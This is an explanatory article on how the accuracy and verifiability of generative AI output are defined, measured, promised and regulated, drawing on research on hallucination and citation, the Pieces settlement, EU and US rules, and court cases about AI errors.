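# Accurate and verifiable AI outputs: what a commitment to them means and how it is measured

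## What accuracy and verifiability mean for generated text

Customers, courts and regulators ask that text written by generative AI systems be accurate and verifiable. Text is accurate if its statements are true, and verifiable if a reader can confirm those statements from the sources cited for them. Somebody will usually act on the text without redoing the work, whether it is a contract summary, a legal memo or a chatbot's reply to a customer. Neither property guarantees the other, since a statement can be true but have no source, or match its source and still be false because the source is wrong.

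Accuracy and verifiability apply first to individual claims, and then to whole documents. A claim is a single statement that someone can judge on its own as true or false, or as supported or unsupported. A source is a document, supplied by the user or found by the system, that someone checks a claim against.

### How a language model composes text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the user's request, the text so far and billions of stored numbers called weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

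The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers set a model's weights. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. They then build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A commitment to accuracy has to apply to the system, because the same model can do much better or worse depending on which documents it receives.

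Pre-training has no step that sorts true statements from false ones. The model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, and, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains, no "true/false" label comes attached to any statement. Spelling follows regular patterns, so models rarely get it wrong. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. In a paper of the same title, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically that the usual training objective would produce a model that makes some errors even if the training text contained none. They also warn against blaming the word-by-word procedure, since human speakers produce one word at a time too. On their analysis the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all. (Why models then guess instead of abstaining has to do with how tests award points.)

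A model can write a fluent sentence without a source behind it. Suppose it writes that a supplier must give 30 days' notice. Those words may reflect the contract in question or the many other contracts in the training data that have a 30-day clause, and the sentence reads the same either way. Researchers call what the model's weights retain from training parametric memory, or simply memory. It does not record which document a fact came from.

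### What retrieval-augmented generation changes

The common remedy is to fetch documents first and give them to the model to answer from. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content, and a second network did the same for the user's question. The program then fetched the handful of passages whose vectors best matched the question's, joined each passage to the question, and passed the result to a model that wrote the answer. For a question *x*, a fetched passage *z* and an answer *y* made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, one version of their system computed

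$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x) \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

The probability of the answer is the sum of its probabilities given each passage, weighted by how well that passage matches the question. The *z* in the last term is the important part, because it makes each next word depend on the passage as well as on the model's weights.

Current systems work in the same order. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard arrangement, in which a program encodes the documents in advance and stores them in a searchable index, and the model receives the retrieved passages alongside the question. When a user uploads a contract, the system can skip the search, but the model still writes with the document in its input.

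A model that is given fetched passages can still answer from memory. On a benchmark of real Google queries, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no fetched passage held the answer, whereas a system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. They counted this as an advantage, and it is one for general knowledge, but it is a worry for questions about a contract because the answer then comes from somewhere other than the contract.

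How closely a model follows its documents when they conflict with its memory seems to depend a good deal on the model and its instructions. *FIDES* (2026), which proposes a new way of choosing each next word, reports that models frequently ignore the documents and fall back on memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) found nearly the reverse in a model told to answer only from the passages. It abstained in all 147 runs when the passages were true but irrelevant, and it followed passages that had been corrupted. The model was about six points more accurate with no passages (83.7%) than with those a normal search fetched, though this comparison is loose because the instructions also differed. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered correctly from memory but responded "Not enough information" when given passages that didn't answer the question.

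Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, directly measured the share of answers that come from memory. They changed a fact, typically a date, everywhere it appeared in the fetched passages and asked the question again. They counted an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the changed fact and from memory if it gave the original. Across six small open models, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that this test could classify. The rate depends on the size of the change. For one model, it fell from 8.2% to 4.6% when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years instead of 18 to 40. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

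Whether a passage supports a claim is therefore a separate question from whether the model drew the claim from it. Abbas and colleagues go further and hold that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. That seems too strong for a reader who is checking the claim. If the contract has a 45-day clause, the clause confirms the claim, however the model arrived at it. The claim's origin matters when the document is unusual or recently amended, because a model relying on memory then gives the usual term and cites a clause that contradicts it.

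### One answer, scored three ways

A contract has three relevant terms: invoices are payable within 45 days of receipt, late payments bear interest of 1.5% a month, and either party may leave on 60 days' notice. A user asks an AI system to summarize these terms. The system has the contract as source 1 and an irrelevant press release as source 2. Its answer makes four claims.

| Claim | Source cited | True? | Supported by the contract? |
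|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Payment is due within 45 days | 1, the contract | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Late interest is 1.5% a year | 1, the contract | No | No |
| (c) Either side may leave on 60 days' notice | 2, the press release | Yes | Yes |
| (d) The supplier is based in Ohio | None | Yes | No |

Factual accuracy measures whether claims are true, wherever they came from. Three of the four claims are true, so the answer scores 75%. Faithfulness, which many papers call groundedness, measures whether the source given to the model supports the claims. Here the source is the contract, which supports only (a) and (c), so the answer scores 50%. If we count whole answers instead of claims, the error rate is 100%, because the only answer contains an error. All three figures are correct, so a vendor could quote 75% accuracy while an unhappy customer quotes a 100% error rate.

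Verifiability is whether a reader can confirm each claim from the sources cited for it. In this answer, the citations let a reader confirm only (a). Claim (c) is true and the contract supports it, but its citation leads to a press release about something else, so the reader must either search for the clause or take the claim on trust.

Claim (b) shows why the percentage of claims that are wrong can be a misleading measure of harm. On a $100,000 invoice paid a year late, the charge is $1,500 at 1.5% a year and $18,000 at 1.5% a month, before any compounding. The $16,500 difference comes from one wrong word in a sentence that has the right number and cites the right document.

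Truth and faithfulness agree for most of this example because a contract makes its terms true, whereas a news article only reports events. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated the two properties by having trained annotators compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. In one example, a summary mentioned "the 2016 London mayoral election". The year was correct but, like claim (d), absent from the source. The same summary also named a Conservative politician who does not exist. Over 90% of the material that the systems of the time added from outside the article was wrong.

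Maynez and colleagues thought a summary could include true information that is not in the source document if it made the summary better, but they noted that researchers had reached no consensus. Journalists' own summaries often include such additions. For a summary of a contract, a stricter rule that allows no additions seems right, mainly because the reader cannot tell a true addition from a false one without checking other sources.

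### The "according to" test

People need a shared rule to judge consistently whether a source supports a claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard one, called Attributable to Identified Sources. The system must supply a source with its statement, and the statement passes if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to the source, [statement]."

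Whether a statement is supported depends on the source it is checked against. In one example, "According to the contract, either side may leave on 60 days' notice" is supported, but "According to the contract, late interest is 1.5% a year" is not. The 60-day claim is also unsupported if it is attributed to the press release instead of the contract.

A statement must be understandable on its own before anyone can check it. Rashkin and colleagues use a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as an example. A user asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old." Nobody can check that sentence in isolation, because "he" could be anyone. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not enough, since he was 25 for only one year of his life. A rater instead checks the full meaning that the conversation gives the reply, which is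 that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. A source that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports that statement even though it never gives his age, because the test allows a reader to do arithmetic.

Raters judge each statement in two stages. They first read it with any earlier conversation but without the source, and report whether they understand all of it. The source is hidden at this stage because raters who can see it tend to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out without noticing. They then see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the statement. An output fails if it contains even one unsupported detail, uses misleading wording, or leaves out important context.

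Raters can disagree about how to apply that last rule. Claim (a) omits "of receipt", and a strict rater could fail it because 45 days from the invoice date is a different deadline. It passes in the scores above as a fair short answer. Raters of real answers will often meet such cases and should record how they decided them. Background knowledge raises a similar problem. To confirm a total running time for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy from the lengths of three films, a rater must already know that those three films make up the trilogy.

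Rashkin and colleagues test generated text against its source. They deliberately avoid judging whether the text is true in absolute terms, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

### Citing everything, and citing it correctly

A system could pass the test on every sentence it cited and provide no citations for the rest. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) closed this gap in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They took the term "verifiability" from Wikipedia, where it is a core content policy. Under their definition, systems must cite comprehensively, so that citations fully support every statement about the outside world, and accurately, so that every citation supports the statement it is attached to.

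Both demands are necessary because a system can meet either one alone without being much use. It could be comprehensive by attaching every page on the internet to every sentence, or accurate by citing a source for one safe sentence and nothing else. The contract answer fails on both counts because (d) has no citation and the citations on (b) and (c) do not support them. Commercial products also did poorly in early 2023, when Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported an average of 51.5% of the sentences from four search engines.

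They require no source for questions to the user or for statements a system makes about itself, but they do require one for "The Pope is Catholic", since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Following this literally in a business document would be tiresome, but it prevents the system whose reliability is in doubt from deciding what is too obvious to cite.

A citation can also fail when the source is real but does not support the claim. Checking only that the source exists will not catch this error. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions for language models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim cites the real SimpleQA paper with correct details, but that paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

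### What a citation cannot settle

Suppose the parties to the contract later sign an amendment that cuts the payment period to 30 days, but nobody gives it to the system. Claim (a) is now false, even though it is still faithful to source 1 and its citation still supports it. The system could score perfectly on verifiability despite this error, and the citation might reassure readers that the claim is true.

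A source can be partisan as well as out of date. If a supplier's press release calls it the market leader, then "the supplier is the market leader", with a citation to the release, passes the "according to" test. Wording can help, because the release does establish that "the supplier describes itself as the market leader". Sources can also contradict each other, and then somebody has to decide which one prevails. Lawyers have rules for this when a contract has been amended, but there may be no rule that everyone would accept for two conflicting market reports.

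Conversely, a claim can be true but have no source that the reader can reach. The manager may know that the supplier is in Ohio from having visited. The evidence for other claims is behind a paywall, in a confidential file or in a phone call that nobody recorded. Under a strict verifiability rule, the system must leave such claims out even when they are true.

Verifiable text can go unverified simply because checking it takes time, even when the sources are available. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and check the claims in ten AI answers to research questions. The work took around ten hours for a little over 120 claims, because the students had to understand the cited papers first.

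### What "hallucination" refers to

An AI system's errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning claims presented as fact that are false or unsupported. Using "false or unsupported" as a single test obscures a disagreement about what to compare the claim with.

Kalai and colleagues compare generated text with the world and define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. By that definition, the contract answer contains one hallucination, (b). Maynez and colleagues compare the text with the supplied document and count anything the document does not support, so they would count both (b) and (d). They call (b) intrinsic because it misstates something in the document, and (d) extrinsic because it adds something from outside. Because (d) is true, they would also call it a "factual hallucination", which is a contradiction under the first definition because a hallucination there must be false.

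Output can also be judged against the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the input, and treats factual error as a separate problem. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 which city last hosted the Summer Olympics. It answers Tokyo, which is wrong because Paris had since hosted, but the answer is not a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another, a model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the input. The distinction helps developers decide whether to update a model's information or fix how it uses the information it has. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators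 Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it for this purpose. It is of little use to customers, who would want the false Tokyo answer counted as a failure.

This definition is also hard to apply. Whether (d) is a hallucination depends on whether the supplier's address was in the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a fact elsewhere, so disagreement with a Wikipedia article proves little. They instead require citations, and count a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or does not contain the content. Under their rule, (b) and (c) in the contract answer would count as hallucinated and (d) would be excluded because it cites nothing, so two of the three remaining claims would be hallucinations.

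The same four-sentence answer therefore has a hallucination rate of 25%, 50% or 67%, depending on the definition, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every definition depends on the same three choices, usually unstated: which reference fixes what is true, how much of that reference the model could see, and how to resolve conflicts between sources. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would call the reply a hallucination, but one who works on general questions would not. The same difference explains how a new model can improve on tests of faithfulness and get worse on tests of factual accuracy.

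Under their own definition, each claim is true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. With the contract as the sole reference, (d) is unknown, so the count drops back to one. Anyone drafting a commitment about summaries of this contract therefore has to specify in writing that the reference is the signed contract with its amendments, that a later amendment overrides the original text, and whether a statement found in neither the contract nor its amendments counts as an error.

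## What has been promised and what the law requires

A drafter who settles those points for one contract has written a testable promise, but companies rarely go that far. Their commitments on accuracy include statements of principle, product claims, error rates and contractual warranties, listed here roughly from the hardest to the easiest for an outsider to show the company has broken.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a list of commitments that leading AI companies accepted in 2023, is a statement of principle. The companies' duty under it to "do right by the public and earn the people's trust" is not tied to any particular number of false answers.

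Product claims are bolder. LexisNexis advertised its legal research assistant, Lexis+ AI, as delivering "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". One counterexample would refute this, but the wording is narrower than it looks. It can mean only that every linked case exists, and a real case can still fail to support the sentence it is attached to. (Researchers who tested legal tools sold in such terms found plenty of errors in the answers.)

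A numerical claim can be checked by counting errors. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical notes, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. That number became the subject of a state investigation.

A warranty would go further and make the vendor pay if its product missed the stated accuracy figure. Standard contracts tend to leave that risk with the customer. OpenAI, for example, tells customers in its terms of use not to rely on output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". Software vendors commonly warrant that a product will perform substantially as its documentation describes, but a wrong answer doesn't breach that warranty if the documentation contains no accuracy figure. A customer who wants a warranty of accuracy will usually have to negotiate one.

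### What companies promised the White House

Sixteen companies signed the 2023 commitments: seven that July, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024. None of the eight commitments concerns the accuracy of outputs. They cover red-teaming (attacking systems to find their faults), sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

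The commitment on public reporting comes closest to a promise of accurate outputs. Signatories agreed to publish reports on major new models, including their "significant limitations in performance". A company could keep this promise even if its model often fabricated information, as long as it reported the problem. At first, the promise applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

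Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the signatories had kept their commitments. The commitments contained no criteria for judging this, so the researchers split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if those documents showed that the company had met the indicator.

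The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues accept that some companies have security reasons for not publishing.

These recommendations apply equally well to promises about accuracy. A commitment should state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. It should fit the kind of company making it, and the public should be able to verify it, for instance through a report six months later on what the company did for each commitment.

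The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary too. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of it as "police yourselves". Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027. None of these reported terms commits the companies to any level of accuracy, though an auditor could in principle test whether outputs are accurate.

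### The Pieces settlement

The best-documented dispute over an advertised hallucination rate was in Texas and involved Pieces, which sells software that writes summaries and notes inside a hospital's electronic health record. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate under 1 in 100,000.

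Those two rates are the same number, so a reader would need to know how "critical" differs from "severe", and what the 100,000 are. If they are summaries, the rate allows up to 54 severe hallucinations in 5.4 million summaries. If they are claims, and a typical summary makes 20 claims, it allows up to 1,080. A reader would also need to know whether the definition of a hallucination includes omissions, because a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy can do serious harm without containing a false statement.

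In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. Paxton's office considered the advertised rates "likely inaccurate" and alleged that they may have broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The act allows civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles With Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces paid nothing but signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, an agreement that a state accepts instead of suing.

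The assurance mainly requires Pieces to disclose information. When Pieces uses a metric in its advertising, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result or, according to Kelley Drye, have a third-party auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces must not mislead customers about its products' accuracy, and it must tell them about known limitations and about misuses that make inaccurate output or harm to individuals more likely. Paxton also wanted hospitals to consider whether such products are appropriate and train their staff accordingly.

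Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It added that the agreement focused solely on that rate, that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, and that the terms expire after five years, which it called unusual. The state can also end the terms after one year if Pieces asks.

The settlement did not produce a competing measurement of the AI error rate, so nobody outside the dispute can tell who was right about it. It is a modest precedent, in which a state treated an AI error rate as an ordinary advertising claim. As a remedy, the state required the company to publish how it defined and measured the rate, which a customer would need to know to repeat the measurement.

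### Accuracy duties in Europe

Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the most direct legal duty of accuracy. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum and leaves the choice of metric largely to the provider. For most high-risk systems, providers also assess their own compliance. A declared figure is therefore a useful starting point for questions but does not certify that the system is accurate enough.

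Most business writing falls outside this duty, because "high-risk" refers to listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education. A legal research tool is generally high-risk when it helps judges but not when it is sold to a law firm.

The duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

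The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to AI systems of any risk level that process personal data. Its accuracy principle requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this principle. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. The second, in March 2025, was on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

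These complaints use a different idea of accuracy from Article 15, under which a provider can declare a level of accuracy across thousands of outputs. The GDPR protects each person, so a system that is right about 99.9% of people still fails Holmen by making false statements about him. Noyb also argues that a general warning about mistakes does not remedy a false statement about someone. If regulators agree, the usual disclaimer would give providers less protection.

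On November 30, 2026, the Dutch data protection and consumer authorities published draft guidance on customer service chatbots, which is open for comment until January 11, 2027. *Dutch regulators draft chatbot guidance* (Robinson, 2026) summarizes it in five principles. Organizations should tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, make it usable by everyone, give correct information, provide a staff member when the chatbot cannot help, and test it regularly. The principle of giving correct information allows no errors, and no current system will meet it every time, so the testing and the access to staff probably matter more in practice.

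### The American rule on "truth-seeking" models

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires US federal agencies to include a form of accuracy requirement in their contracts for language models. Agencies may buy only models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the first, models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

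The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order in December 2025. It has agencies ask vendors for documents such as acceptable use policies and summaries of how a model was built and tested, and for a way to report outputs that break the principles. Neither the order nor the guidance specifies an error rate or a test set. Under the order, a vendor that loses a contract for noncompliance may have to pay the cost of taking its system out of service, even though nobody has defined the standard well enough to measure compliance.

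### Who is responsible for a false answer

Courts have begun to decide whether companies are responsible for text generated by the AI systems they run. The most far-reaching decision so far may be a Munich court's June 2026 ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams.

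Search engines usually have some protection from liability when they list other people's pages. The Munich court held that the summaries were Google's own words, so Google was directly liable for false claims in them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, points out that this reasoning could apply to every AI answer engine if it is upheld. It may not be, as Tech Times reports in *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) that Google has announced an appeal.

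If the company is the author of a summary, linking to sources probably will not shift the blame for a false sentence. A Canadian tribunal had already reached a similar result on a small scale. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after traveling, but linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow this. The customer could have found the error by following the link, but the tribunal still made Air Canada pay because the customer had no reason to know that one part of the airline's website was more reliable than another.

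Disclaimers have helped an AI company defend itself in court at least once in the United States. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and partly because the journalist had not believed the story. These cases arose under different laws and do not strictly conflict, but a company that operates in several countries would be unwise to rely on a disclaimer.

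### Rules for people who file documents in court

Courts have been stricter with the people who use AI than with the companies that sell it. On September 18, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit proposed a rule on AI-assisted filings, which it has since adopted. The court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page shows that the court published its 2027 rules on November 20 and that they take effect on January 1.

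The 10th Circuit's new rule requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The September proposal also covered the legal analysis, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting. If a filer breaks the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, decide or dismiss the appeal, or order payment of a penalty or the opponent's legal fees.

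Lawyers already had to check their filings, the court's clerk told Reuters. The Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, but the Tenth Circuit went ahead because the fake citations kept coming. The Connecticut state judges' rule goes further in one respect by covering AI-generated evidence as well as citations, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

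These rules are easier to test than anything the companies promised the White House. They apply to each citation or quotation. The cited authority must exist and contain any quoted words, a named person is responsible for checking, and no errors are permitted. This kind of check can miss a real case that is quoted accurately but does not support the argument.

### What failures have cost

The Tenth Circuit punished misuse of generative AI even before its new rule was in place. Rashonna Moore, who had no lawyer, appealed after a lower court dismissed her employment claims because she had filed them too late. The Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal and ruled in the alternative that it would dismiss her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. Moore would have lost anyway, but the same sanction could make someone with a stronger case lose a valid claim. The stakes were higher in New Mexico,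 where a defense lawyer appealing a murder conviction filed a brief with police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up, as KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports.

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher and data consultant, collects such cases in a public database. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated AI content, usually an invented citation. It has more than a thousand entries from around the world. According to Henderson, Charlotin found that cases fell in 2026 and attributes the decline to greater awareness and better models.

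Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book a colleague had never written. The report also cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and refunded the last installment of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed, but a reader of the original could not have known which parts to trust.

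Incidents like these show that a kind of failure happens and what harm it can do. They don't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI or how many errors went unnoticed. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.1% of a million. In court, the opposing side has a motive to look up every citation, and the judge may do so too. A consultant's report usually has no such readers, and Deloitte's errors came to light because one reader happened to know the field.

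Trends in these counts are hard to interpret for the same reason. If use of AI doubles while the error rate falls by a third, the number of incidents rises by a third. If lawyers start checking citations before they file, incidents fall even if the models are no better. Charlotin's two explanations for the recent decline are both plausible, and we can't distinguish between them from the number of cases alone.

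### What a testable commitment must specify

A vendor and a customer need to agree on at least eight points if they want a promise that either of them could test. The wording below is one option for contract summaries.

| Point to settle | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Summaries of signed supply contracts in English, up to 100 pages long |
| Model version | The named model with its current instructions and search settings; any change requires a new test |
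| Unit counted | Each claim in a summary |
| Denominator | All claims in the summaries tested, including claims without a citation |
| Standard of evidence | The signed contract and its amendments support the claim, and later amendments prevail |
| Severity | Errors in amounts, dates, parties or termination rights are serious and have their own, lower limit |
| Abstentions | The vendor reports them separately; "not stated" is an error if the contract does contain the term |
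| Who checks | Two lawyers whom the vendor does not employ, working from a random sample |

The model version is easy to forget because a vendor may keep the same product name for years while replacing the model underneath. A figure measured on the old model then no longer describes the current product. Changes to the instructions or the search step can matter as much as a change of model.

Serious errors need their own limit because an overall error rate counts the $16,500 interest error in the earlier contract summary the same as a misspelled street name. A vendor could meet a 1% limit on all errors with a system whose few mistakes were nearly all about money. The parties should list which errors count as serious before the test. Otherwise they will argue about each one afterward, when they already know the result.

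Which of two products has the lower error rate can depend on how declined questions are counted. Suppose a customer asks each product 100 answerable questions. Product A answers 20, gets one wrong and declines the rest. Product B answers 95 and gets three wrong. A has the lower error rate as a share of questions (1% against 3%), but B has the lower rate as a share of answers (3.2% against 5%). B is clearly more useful if somebody checks its answers, but a customer who acts on them unchecked might reasonably prefer A's one mistake to B's three. The contract should therefore specify whether the error rate is a share of questions or of answers, and limit the share of answerable questions that the system may decline.

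To check the promise, a customer needs the outputs, the source documents and a record of which version produced each summary, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep them and hand them over. The contract should also state how many claims the reviewers will check, because confirming a very low error rate takes a very large sample.

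## Ways of attaching sources to generated text

Reviewers who check a sample of claims have to trace each one to its source, and how long this takes depends largely on how the system attached the source. Some systems cite passages as they write, while others finish the text and then look for evidence. Both methods put a marker at the end of a sentence, but their citations fail in different ways.

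### Citing while writing

The simplest method is to number the passages, put them before the user's question and instruct the model to follow each sentence with the numbers of the passages it relies on. The model generates a marker such as "source 1" in the same way as any other word. A program can easily confirm that source 1 exists, but the procedure doesn't compare the sentence with the passage. The model can therefore attach the wrong number, as in claim (c) of the contract summary, or no number, as in claim (d).

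The reader can open source 1 and look for the claim, which takes much longer in a 100-page contract than in a 100-word passage. A working link is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that links from leading models worked at least 94% of the time, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed a check against the linked page.

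A quotation shows the reader which passage in a source is meant to support an answer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system trained to quote its evidence. A program sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model text from the results. The model then wrote an answer, followed by a document's title and a quotation from that document. While the model wrote the quotation, the software let it choose only tokens that continued an exact passage of the retrieved text, so the model could not misquote.

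To teach GopherCite which quotations to choose, Menick and colleagues paid raters to compare pairs of answers. The raters also judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The researchers trained a second model on about 33,000 rated pairs to predict these judgments. GopherCite then generated up to 64 answers to each new question, and the second model selected the one with the highest predicted score.

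Raters found the chosen answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence selected by people. Without selection among candidates, the same model's first answer passed only 50.4% of the time. On 121 questions that needed an explanation, the best version scored 67%. When the system declined the 30% of questions with the lowest predicted scores, the rates rose to about 90% on the factual questions and 80% on those needing an explanation.

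A genuine quotation may not support the answer it accompanies. Menick and colleagues also tested a model that had seen only a few examples of the format and quoted under the same constraint. All its quotations were genuine, but it passed on only 20.7% of the explanatory questions. An answer can also be supported but false, for example when the source describes a fictional world. This is partly why GopherCite showed no improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers.

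GopherCite wrote its answer before its quotation. For a question *q* and retrieved documents *c*, the probability of the whole output was

$$P(\text{answer}, \text{quote} \mid q, c) = P(\text{answer} \mid q, c)\; P(\text{quote} \mid \text{answer}, q, c)$$

The model wrote its answer first and then produced a quotation to fit it, so the answer didn't depend on the quotation. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the reason for the answer.

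### Structured citations

Some current products use ordinary software, rather than the model, to copy the cited text. Anthropic's *Citations* documents one such feature for developers building on its Claude models. The software splits each supplied document into sentences. The model writes its answer and indicates, in a fixed format, which sentences it is citing. The software then uses these references to return the cited text and its location, given as a range of characters in a plain text file or pages in a PDF.

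In the May 2026 version of the documentation, Anthropic described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In a guide for developers, it also states that the feature will cite only supplied documents and locations. Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, the feature had better recall and precision than simply instructing a model to cite.

A valid pointer establishes that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the claim. Suppose the system repeats the mistake in claim (b) and writes that late interest is 1.5% a year. It could still cite the contract's actual words, "1.5% a month", with a valid pointer. A reader who sees the claim and the quotation side by side can catch the error in seconds, whereas a reader given only "source 1" would have to search the whole contract.

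The feature can also leave a claim without a citation. When Anthropic shows developers how to extract a list of values from a document, it tells them to check that each value has a citation, because the software doesn't guarantee one. If a developer asks for only JSON, a data format that other programs can read, the response may contain few or no citations. This matters for businesses, which often want contract terms in a database.

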